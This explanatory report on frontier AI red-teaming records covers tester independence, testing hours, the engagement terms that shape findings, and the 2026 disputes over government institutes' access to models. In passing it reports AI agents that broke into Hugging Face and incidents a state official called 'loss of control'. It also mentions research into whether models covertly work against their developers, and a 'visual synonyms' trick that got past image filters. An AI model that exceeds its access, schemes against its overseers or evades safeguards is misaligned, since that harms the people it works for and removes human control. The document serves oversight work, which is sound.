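# Red-teaming records before frontier model release: testers, hours, findings and resolutions

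## What a red-teaming record is

Red teaming means trying to make an AI model or its safeguards fail, so that the developer can find the failures and fix them. Companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time) do this before they release a new one. Their own staff do part of the work, and government institutes, independent testing organisations and individual experts do the rest.

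A red-teaming record is the full account of who tested a model, for how long and with what access, what they found, and what the developer did about it. The public normally sees only part of this record, in the system card that the developer publishes with the model to describe its testing and safeguards. Some companies call this document a model card.

### Origins

The term "red teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams against the country's own classified computer systems.

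In cybersecurity, red teaming acquired fixed procedures, such as written rules of engagement and an orderly process for reporting flaws to a system's owner. AI developers adopted the name faster than the procedures. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. The AI papers reported no pre-engagement stage, in which testers and client settle the scope and the rules. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, but the gap helps explain why public accounts of AI red teaming vary so much.

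*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's use of outside red teamers to DALL-E 2, an image generator it launched in 2022. For large language models, the usual starting point is GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe it in August 2022, and gave them early versions of the model as well as versions with safeguards still in development. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the exercise and warns that it was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". The 2024 paper also lists the system cards in which OpenAI later reported such work, from GPT-4 to o1. The system card became the usual place to report it.

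The matter became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California sued OpenAI. The suit was over incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control", of which the attorney general counted 80, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### From training to the release decision

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, then trains it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse certain requests. The developer saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model at particular points in its training, and then builds safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model's release that September, describes a typical arrangement. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biological,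 chemical or cyber risks, a second model judges them and blocks dangerous answers, and staff or automated systems can restrict or ban an account.

Testers can come in at any of these points, and the choice affects what they can learn. Ahmad and colleagues set out four stages:

- A snapshot without safeguards gives the developer an early view of the underlying risk, but such a model is awkward to use and may not display everything it could do.
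- A version with some safeguards lets testers try its trained refusals. It still differs from the product.
- A version with both trained refusals and outside filters comes closer, though account enforcement may be missing.
- The released system has every safeguard in place, and by then users have it too.

Internal teams can work at all four stages. They generally set the first priorities, because they know what the new model is likely to be good at and see the early results. External testers tend to join late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, says that until recently external tests often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. It argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here, since it is preparing to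 do the deeper kind of work it recommends. But its point about timing holds, because testing the final model cannot reveal what earlier versions did on the company's own systems.

GPT-4 is one of the exceptions to the late arrival. Outside testing can even continue after launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-4o's red teamers received successive snapshots from early March to late June 2024, although the model launched on 13 May. miclchen made the compilation with AI help and asks readers to check the originals.

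The release decision comes last. For Astra, OpenAI's staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group used the report in making a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. A record needs dates partly because a finding that arrives after the decision cannot have influenced it.

### Red teaming, capability evaluation, safeguard testing and audit

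People use "red teaming" to mean almost any safety test. Four activities should have separate names, because a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

Capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A higher score means the model could do more harm if misused, but it doesn't measure whether the safeguards would prevent that misuse.

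Safeguard testing measures how well the protections work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, sent a safeguarded version of Astra some requests it should refuse and some harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older system, refused 66.2% and allowed 99%, so Astra refused more of what it should but also somewhat more harmless requests.

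Red teamers act as opponents who adapt. When a model refuses a request, they change the wording or the setting and try again. While testing DALL-E, for instance, red teamers got past the defences against sexually explicit images with "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like forbidden ones. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system. Red teaming a safeguard is the adversarial part of safeguard testing, but red teamers also work on models without safeguards to find risks that nobody has thought of yet.

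An audit examines the developer's methods and evidence, and the auditor may never use the model. The nearest example is in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it to be as harmful as possible to estimate the worst case. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that, so the company asked external assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. The company calls this a methodology review, which is more accurate than "audit" because the assessors gave advice and had no standard against which to pass or fail anything.

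What counts as red teaming can change even within one company. In the 2024 paper, Ahmad and colleagues counted scientists who assessed o1's skill with biological protocols among the external red teamers. A year later, OpenAI called this kind of work "subject-matter expert probing", in which specialists try their own tasks on the model and rate its help, and explicitly distinguished it from red teaming. Because two system cards can use different names for the same kind of work, a record has to describe what the testers did as well as what the developer calls it.

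### Four versions of the record

The most detailed red-teaming record is the developer's internal log. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a typical entry contains the tester's prompts, the model's answers, the category of harm, a risk level and notes on how the tester chose that level. A useful log also records the fix and a check that the fix worked. The developer's safety and security staff normally read the log, while those who decide on the release usually get a summary. Publishing the full log would be unwise because it contains working attacks.

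An outside tester's report covers only what that tester did, and the developer ordinarily reads it first. The terms of engagement determine how much anyone else sees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four possibilities: no public information, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. A statement that the review took place can include the developer's name, the purpose and the dates without disclosing what the testers found.

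The third version is a report to a regulator, written where a law or code calls for one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) mentions California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in connection with such reports. The report can include confidential details that a public document would have to leave out.

The system card is public, but it is the version furthest from the tests themselves. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of the internal report, without details that might help attackers. The card also summarizes much of what outside testers concluded. The text can change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September 2026, and one revision corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. Citations of a system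 card should therefore include the version's date.

### Model M, an invented example

Model M does not exist, and neither does its developer. Before release, three sets of outsiders test it:

- a government institute, with 4 people for 8 working days of 7 hours;
- an independent evaluator, with 2 people for 5 such days;
- 30 contracted experts, for 10 hours each.

Together they report 12 findings. A finding is any documented result, including a test that found nothing or that the testers could not complete, so some of the 12 may not be flaws.

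The developer's log should hold all 12 findings, with the transcripts. The institute's report would cover only its own findings. A regulator might receive the most serious ones. The system card might reduce everything to one sentence, "the model was extensively red-teamed".

### What a reader would need to know

That sentence could be true of Model M, but a developer could also write it about a model that three contractors tried for an afternoon, because "extensively" has no agreed meaning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety plans, quotes one plan's similarly vague commitment to "Rigorous testing by internal security teams, supplemented by external experts, to identify weaknesses". The plan scored 10% on outside replication of safeguard tests, partly because it gave no detail on the process, the expertise required or the methods.

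Before trusting the sentence about Model M, a reader would need answers to these questions:

1. Who did the testing, and what ties do they have to the developer? OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists red teamers by name. The Astra card names several outside testers, but refers to the firms that specialised in jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) only as four private organisations.
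2. How many people worked, and for how many hours? For those four firms OpenAI gives no hours. It does estimate 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated red teaming, which is a measure of machine time and cannot be compared with a person's working day.
3. Which version of the model did they test? *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, asks developers to disclose whether the results come from a version other than the released one.
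4. What could the testers see and use? The four firms testing Astra learned at which stage a safeguard had blocked them, which ordinary users do not.
5. What did their instructions tell them to look for? In the experiments in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), the type of risk named in the instructions shifted the results about as much as the choice of model did. An exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that it never looked for.
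6. What counted as a failure? The four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which concerned both how much forbidden material an attack opened up and how far it weakened the model's abilities. Lesser jailbreaks may have fallen below that bar. OpenAI's own searches did find further jailbreaks that drew out help with exploiting software flaws, and the company put mitigations in place.
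7. What did the testers find, and what did they not finish? The UK's AI Security Institute could not complete some of its planned tests of how well humans can monitor Astra, and noted that limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis.
8. What did the developer do about each finding, and did anyone repeat the test afterwards? Without that loop, Majumdar and colleagues argue, red teaming becomes merely "performative".
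9. Did the people who approved the release have the findings in front of them when they decided?
10. What does the public account omit, and why? *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) asks for an explicit list of withheld items, with a justification, a route by which others can get access and a condition for looking at the decision again.
11. Can anyone other than the developer confirm the answers? Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* points out. Outside testers do not settle the matter by their presence either: Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the field's independence even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with it.

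## Who tests the model and on what terms

Outside testers usually work on a model because its developer invited them. The developer controls their access, often pays them, and can decline to invite them again. Even the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, depends on companies choosing to cooperate. A list of testers should therefore include the terms of their work, so that readers can judge how free the testers were to find fault.

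### How a developer engages an outside tester

Most engagements follow similar steps, though there is no fixed procedure. Much of the detail below comes from a report on third-party assessments that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, published in August 2025. The example is the independent evaluator that assigned two people to Model M for five days.

1. The developer selects an evaluator. It needs people who understand the risk in question and who also know how to draw out everything a model can do. The Forum warns that few people combine the two.
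2. Both sides sign an agreement on scope, dates, confidentiality, payment and publication. Sinha and colleagues found no such stage in the AI papers they reviewed, yet the scope agreed here limits what the results can show.
3. The evaluator passes security checks. The Frontier Model Forum expects strict rules for handling data, confidentiality agreements and access controls, and wants evaluators to demonstrate them before they receive anything sensitive. This matters most when the developer hands over a version with fewer safeguards than the public will get.
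4. The developer provides access to the model, to documents or to both. The Forum's principle is "only the minimum information necessary", and in practice the developer judges what is necessary.
5. The evaluator runs its tests, ideally with a contact at the developer who can answer questions and repair a broken account.
6. The evaluator reports to the developer, which can point out errors and start on fixes. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told Huo that evaluations can feed a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before the release decision.
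7. The developer reviews whatever the evaluator wants to publish. The agreement they signed at the start settles whether the developer may only take out secrets or may also touch the conclusions.

Each of the 30 experts contracted to test Model M receives an account and instructions, then submits transcripts and ratings. None of them writes a public report, so the public learns about their work only through the developer.

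### What outside testing is for

The Frontier Model Forum gives three purposes for third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. A result means something different under each.

In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own work. They can rerun a test, which makes most sense when a result is surprising or falls just short of a danger threshold. They can review the test's design, for instance whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Or they can follow the developer's whole argument from the test results to the release decision, looking for errors such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Each method has limits. A rerun needs a nearly identical model and the exact original procedure, which can be hard to obtain. Reviewing only the design won't reveal that the test ran with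 the wrong settings, and reading only the argument is unlikely to uncover a new attack.

Robustness means examining a safety claim with methods the developer did not use. METR has its own tasks for measuring how much AI research a model can do without help, and Apollo Research has methods for detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Outside red teaming of safeguards also falls into this category. A conclusion deserves more confidence when several groups reach it by different methods. The Forum accepts that a developer's own employees can do some of this work if they are sufficiently separate from the teams that ran the original assessments. A tester described as "independent" may therefore work for the developer, which is a good reason to record who employs each tester.

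Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff it lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the developer then runs. This can greatly improve the testing, but it provides no second opinion, because the specialist is helping to produce the developer's assessment rather than checking it.

OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators, announced in November 2026, show how much these purposes can differ within one programme. As ITPro describes them, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, which is close to confirmation. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it, which is nearer to robustness. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but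 will publish its findings. Its work looks most like supplementation. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, both centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A system card that called all four "external assessors" would be accurate but would not tell readers which of them had checked OpenAI's work.

Because the Forum is made up of the companies whose practices it describes, its account is limited to what they do or have considered, and it leaves them to decide when to involve assessors and how deep the work should go. It provides useful vocabulary but sets no requirement that a company could fail to meet.

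### Five kinds of tester

The ties between tester and developer depend heavily on what sort of tester it is.

- Government institutes have expertise that private groups can't easily obtain, especially in weapons and national security. Taxpayers fund them, but they answer to politicians.
- Non-profit evaluators include METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Philanthropy pays for much of this work. They can choose their research questions, though they can't choose which models they get to see.
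- Commercial evaluators sell testing as a service. Irregular, the security company that set Astra its hacking challenges, is one.
- Contracted individual experts usually work to the developer's instructions. They can bring knowledge of medicine, law or a particular language that no evaluator has on its staff, but the developer decides what to make of their results.
- Partners with a stake in the developer have a direct interest in the release. Microsoft's red team tested OpenAI's GPT-5, and Microsoft is both a large investor in OpenAI and a seller of products built on its models. It has every reason to want serious flaws fixed, since its own customers would suffer from them. It also profits when the model ships. Its findings belong in the record, with the stake stated next to them.

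Some arrangements combine government and private testing. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. The two would design tests together, and developers could have their models tested at Scale. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, each developer could choose whether to share its results with the government. That option weakens the evidence considerably, because a developer could withhold a poor result.

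A tester's ties to developers can also change. In June 2025 Meta, itself a frontier developer, bought a 49% stake in Scale. An entry that called Scale independent of all developers would have needed correcting within four months, so records should date each statement about conflicts of interest.

### The government agreements

AISI began work in November 2023. It receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, and assesses their capabilities and risks. It has no legal power to demand a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could change this, and that AISI meanwhile relies on the companies' goodwill.

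Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). System cards from different years may therefore use different names for it, so a record should give both the name in use at the time of the tests and the current one.

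In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to submit models to both governments' institutes before deployment. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* gives the fullest details for Microsoft. With CAISI, Microsoft would work on better adversarial testing methods, including shared datasets and procedures that other testers could reproduce. With AISI, it would study dangerous capabilities, how well safeguards work, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argued that testing for national security risks has to involve governments because they have expertise that companies lack.

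These agreements cover subjects and cooperation. ITPro's account mentions no minimum testing time, no deadline for handing over a model and no penalty for a company that fails to hand one over. An agreement is therefore weak evidence that an institute tested a particular model before release, so the record needs to show whether it did.

### The 2026 access dispute

Events in September 2026 showed how much pre-release testing depends on developers' goodwill. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without having given it to AISI for testing, although similar US bodies had received it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* calls this the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside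 the US had access. UK officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. But de Zoete also confirmed in his letter that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so not every US company had shut the institute out.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported, from unnamed sources, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is accurate, AISI's early look at Astra either followed a US review or was an exception.

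On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of that report and noted that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately responded to questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is also the interval between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the figure may reflect the timing of the news coverage more than the time AISI spent without the models.

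Also in October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express observed that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Narayan was confident about future testing but said a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

By 1 December AISI was publishing results on GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's hardest simulated cyberattack had taken five months to design, build and secure, and *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours. AISI had access to both models by then, but publication in December doesn't establish that it had access before they launched.

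A system card from that September might not mention AISI because the institute was too busy to test the model, because the developer refused, or because the developer was willing but agreed to wait at the White House's request. Readers would draw a different lesson from each explanation, but they couldn't tell which was true from a list of participants alone.

### Pressure on the US institute

AISI's problem in 2026 was access, whereas CAISI's has been its standing within the US government. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. CAISI hired a director in April who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. The center has also stopped publishing its research,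 and Congress began asking why in August.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

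Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others expect the center to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Outsiders are unlikely to find out who is right while the center publishes nothing. A firmer legal basis might help. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, which a House committee approved in June.

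A record entry that reads "tested by a government institute" is therefore less informative than it seems. It should also state whom the institute reported to and whether it was free to publish.

### Who pays the evaluators

Money is a more direct problem for private evaluators. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, is concerned that evaluators' contracts with the companies whose products they assess can create a conflict of interest.

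METR avoids part of the conflict by refusing payment from developers for its evaluations. It has accepted free model access and credits, which are valuable because heavy use of a frontier model is expensive. However, an evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless its developer provides access. Such help is best disclosed separately from any fee, with an estimate of its value.

An evaluator that expects a harsh report to end its access to future models has a reason to soften the report, even if it takes no fee. METR and AISI need that access as much as a paid evaluator does. But a developer that drops a respected evaluator may have to explain why, as Anthropic found when AISI's absence from the Mythos 5.1 tests became news. This pressure probably protects well-known evaluators most, since a developer could drop a small one without anyone noticing.

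Outside evaluators also depend on the developer's employees being willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators with generous formal access could still miss things an engineer would once have mentioned to them.

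One proposed remedy is to pay evaluators from a common fund instead of having individual companies pay them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that all frontier developers contribute to such a fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. It argues that philanthropy has filled the gap so far but is too unpredictable to support the field. A pooled fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one client, but the money would still come from industry. Because the Forum belongs to the companies being tested, their independence would also depend heavily on who chose the recipients.

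### AEF-1 and its critics

Evaluators have tried to write down the terms on which they should work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of 12 organisations, published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist, and notes that Transluce founded and chairs the network. The speakers billed for the launch came from METR, RAND, SecureBio and other groups that do such testing.

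AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency. On independence, it has a check on evaluators' employment, and it makes an evaluator disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and critic of the network, thinks that this falls well short. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists these gaps:

- The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and job offers that are still pending.
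- An evaluator must disclose ownership by a competitor, but no rule expressly bars a competitor from controlling it.
- The rules are too lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- The prospect of future access can still influence the current evaluation.
- An evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Better drafting could close most of these gaps. For example, a standard can require evaluators to declare every job and consultancy from the past few years and to name their large donors' holdings. But the developer controls future access, and no promise by an evaluator can remove the influence that gives it. Removing that influence would take a law or a commitment from the developer to provide access for several releases.

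In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) also makes the broader charge that the network's members are too close to the industry to count as independent at all. He traces shared funders, many of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that has long financed work on AI risk. He also notes that the head of Guidelight, one of the organisations he examines, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and that a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. These ties show that the field is small and its people know each other, but not that anyone changed a finding, and his most vivid case of a compromised evaluator is invented. Former employees of AI companies are also among the few people with the skills to test these models. Disclosing their history would take almost no effort and would avoid the great loss of expertise that excluding them would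 cause.

The network returned to the subject in September 2026 with an open letter about evaluators who work inside a company. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is stricter about independence. Under its conditions, frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant commercial business with it. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on its findings. The transparency conditions cover the evaluator's methods and findings, the nature of its access and the broader terms of the evaluation. The letter also calls on each company to use several evaluators and to let them disclose where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

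The wording on payment would allow an evaluator to take a flat fee from the developer, so METR's refusal of payment goes further than the letter requires. A firm that tests models and also sells services to the same developers would have difficulty meeting the rule on other business. Microsoft's red team could not meet the ownership condition because Microsoft is a frontier developer.

Even good rules for evaluators may not produce assessments that serve the public. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can contribute to that result if the developer has given it a narrow question.

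### Whether to name the testers

Publishing testers' names lets outsiders check their expertise and ties, as Bak-Coleman did with the staff pages of evaluation groups. It may also help keep testers independent. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that experts who have spent decades building a public reputation are harder to capture or pressure because they have that reputation to lose. Forum AI supplies such experts, so it has an interest in the argument. The reasoning seems sound for an eminent professor, but weaker for an unknown junior contractor.

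Individual testers bear the risks of reporting flaws and being publicly named. At a 2024 workshop, the researcher Deb Raji listed a lack of protection against retaliation among the obstacles that AI auditors face, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024). A contractor who reports an embarrassing flaw may stop getting work, and publishing the contractor's name makes it easier for other companies to avoid hiring that person. Some experts also face a physical risk, because a list of people who know how to turn a pathogen into a weapon would interest the people the testing is meant to stop.

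Organisations have a weaker claim to anonymity than people do. The public record should name them by default, and a developer should give a reason if it withholds a name, as OpenAI did with the four jailbreak specialists that tested Astra. Individuals should be able to choose whether they are named. OpenAI's list of GPT-4o red teamers shows that publishing names is practical, but a tester who prefers privacy can appear as "a virologist with 15 years' laboratory experience and no financial tie to the developer". The developer's internal log should hold the real name. The drawback is that the public has to trust the description unless someone with access to the log confirms it.

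### What the participant entry should state

For each organisation or group of individuals, the entry should give:

- the organisation's name and who employs the testers;
- its role, including whether the work was confirmation, robustness or supplementation;
- the size of the team and its relevant expertise, since independence is no substitute for competence (the EU's AI Office held a workshop on both, which European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces);
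- any payment, who made it and whether it depended on the results, with free access and computing credits listed separately;
- conflicts of interest at the time of testing, including recent jobs, pending offers, shares, close personal ties and the holdings of major funders;
- who set the scope, and whether the tester could change it.

A final line should name any organisation that declined the developer's invitation to test the model, and any that asked to test it but was turned down, with the reason in each case. An organisation that declined may not want this made public, so its consent matters here too. If it objects, the developer can still report that one invited evaluator declined.

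For Model M, a complete entry might look like this:

| | Government institute | Independent evaluator | Contracted experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Robustness | Robustness | Supplementation |
| Team | 4 security and biology specialists | 2 machine-learning researchers | 30 people from 11 professions |
| Payment | None from the developer | No fee; free model access | Hourly fee from the developer |
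| Conflicts | None declared | One tester left the developer 14 months earlier | Three own shares in the developer |
| Scope set by | Institute and developer together | Evaluator | Developer |
| Did not take part | A second institute asked for access, and the developer refused for lack of time | A university group declined the confidentiality terms | None |

The table shows that only two outside testers chose for themselves what to look for in Model M, though the model could still be described as "extensively red-teamed". The two worked for a week, and one of them used to work for the developer.

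## Testing hours and what they show

A developer could describe the independent evaluator's work on Model M as one week, five working days or 70 hours. All three would be accurate, but they measure different things, and published accounts often don't specify the measure. The difference matters most when testers report no problems, because that result is reassuring only if they had enough time to find them.

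### What "hours" can mean

Accounts of testing use at least six measures of time and effort:

- The testing window is the calendar time between an outside tester's first access and the end of its testing. It includes weekends and any days lost to a broken account.
- Working days leave out weekends and holidays. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which miclchen counts as eight days. Only six of those were weekdays, and one of the six was Good Friday.
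- Person-hours are the number of testers multiplied by the hours each worked. For Model M, the government institute put in 4 × 8 × 7 = 224, the independent evaluator 2 × 5 × 7 = 70, and the contracted experts 30 × 10 = 300. The total is 594.
- Hours per risk area are the person-hours spent on one kind of harm. If the institute divided its time equally between security and biology, each received 112 hours. The experts came from 11 professions, so their 300 hours average about 27 per profession.
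- Automated attempts are the prompts or attacks that a program sends. A script can send 100,000 overnight, but many of them may be near-copies of one another.
- Compute is machine time. The 200,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI estimated for part of its automated red teaming of GPT-6 Astra could mean 1,000 chips running for just over eight days, or 100 chips running for 83.

Developers seldom publish the information needed to convert one measure of testing effort into another. According to miclchen, Microsoft's red team spent "several weeks" on GPT-5 with more than 70 experts. That description fits both 700 person-hours (70 people working 10 hours each) and 7,350 person-hours (70 people working 35 hours a week for three weeks).

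### One engagement, two figures

For METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, miclchen quotes a length of 15 days from OpenAI's system card and three weeks from METR's own report. The figures agree if OpenAI counted working days, since 15 working days is three five-day weeks. If OpenAI counted calendar days, METR had only 10 or 11 working days with the models, up to a third fewer than its own figure suggests, and its three weeks may have included preparation or writing. The quoted sentences don't make clear which kind of day OpenAI meant.

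Dates are more useful. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, shared preliminary results on 1 August and described its evaluation as lasting three weeks. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Counting the first and last days, the period from the first checkpoint to the preliminary results was 17 weekdays, and the period from the first checkpoint to the day before release was 20. Whether the evaluation met a 20-day standard therefore depends on which end date is used. It is unclear whether METR still had access in the final week.

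A single figure for testing time can also hide differences between models tested together. In 2024 METR received o1-mini on 28 August and the larger o1-preview on 3 September. It finished evaluating both on 9 September, so it had 12 days with o1-mini but only six with o1-preview.

### The windows that developers have disclosed

The table below draws on miclchen's AI-assisted compilation, whose figures need checking against the originals, and begins with the models of February 2025.

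| Model and release date | Outside tester | Disclosed time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work reported |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | The work, counted in unclear units |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | The evaluation |
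| GPT-5, August 2025 | Microsoft | "Several weeks" | Red teaming of several checkpoints |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | First access to launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | The evaluation |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | 1 week | A window with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
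| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not specified |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week | The window |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | First checkpoint 12 days before launch |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Assessment of two checkpoints |

These figures can't simply be ranked from shortest to longest. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 may have included as little as two or three days of red teaming, so it may not be comparable to AISI's eight days. AISI's seven days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 end at the launch, so the testing must have taken less than seven days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of that engagement as one week in one passage and less than a week in another.

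None of the entries gives person-hours, and the compilation gives the team size only for Microsoft's. AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 could have been a substantial effort by 20 people or a brief look by two.

The table can't show whether testing time is getting longer or shorter either. The compilation leaves out models for which nobody disclosed a duration, and their tests could have been longer or shorter. Its only Google model is Gemini 1.5 Pro from February 2024, whose outside testers had access for "a number of weeks". But testers still ran short of time after the last entry, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra.

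### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. The system card doesn't give the length of Apollo's access, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

Apollo decided it needed to develop further experiments before it could reach a conclusion. According to the system card passage that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected this to take "a significant amount of time", so it gave no formal assessment "at this stage".

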